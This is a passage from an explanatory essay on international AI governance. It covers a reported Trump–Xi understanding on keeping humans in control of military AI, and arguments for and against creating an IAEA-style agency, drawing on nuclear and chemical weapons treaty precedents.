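Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, and called it one of the trip's major achievements. The scope was unclear because he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", but then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version would allow AI to carry out smaller attacks autonomously.

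Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of the meeting, does not mention the military understanding. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The AsiaOne report relies on what Bessent told a television interviewer and mentions no written text. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An inspector would therefore have nothing to check, and neither government could show that the other had broken the understanding.

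Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi can support international safeguards more easily while the United States refuses them, because China has not had to say which of its data centres it would open. The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

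### Is a strong agency worth proposing?

Several prominent people think governments should try to create one anyway. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed other global risks, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW while it was removing Syria's declared chemical weapons. After the Seoul summit in 2024, Robinson repeated a call for an international safety body. *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI* gives her reasons, which were that companies' and governments' promises were still voluntary and that public expertise could not keep up.

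AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports similar support from a candidate to succeed Guterres. Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI governance. But the United States and China can each veto any candidate, and the Secretary-General has no power to regulate either country. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) goes further and calls on governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another "warning shot".

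*Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) sets out the sceptical case that AI is a poor fit for an agency like the IAEA and that governments do not want one. Nuclear technology depends on particular materials found in particular places, and a bomb is expensive and hard to hide, whereas AI weapons may be cheap and easy to hide. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, did not even mention such an agency.

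The technical objection applies less to large training runs, as Belfield argued. The political objection is harder to answer. Supporters of a treaty often reply that rivals agreed on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. The missile and chemical weapons treaties are better examples, because the strongest states accepted inspection themselves. The nuclear treaty exempted the great powers, and the biological one had no inspectors, which let the Soviet Union cheat for years.

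A crisis can quickly make governments more willing to consider ambitious plans. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 the sense of crisis created by the atomic bomb led governments to seriously consider plans that would normally have looked naive. A bad enough AI accident might have the same effect. But even with that sense of crisis, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should go first under the Baruch Plan.
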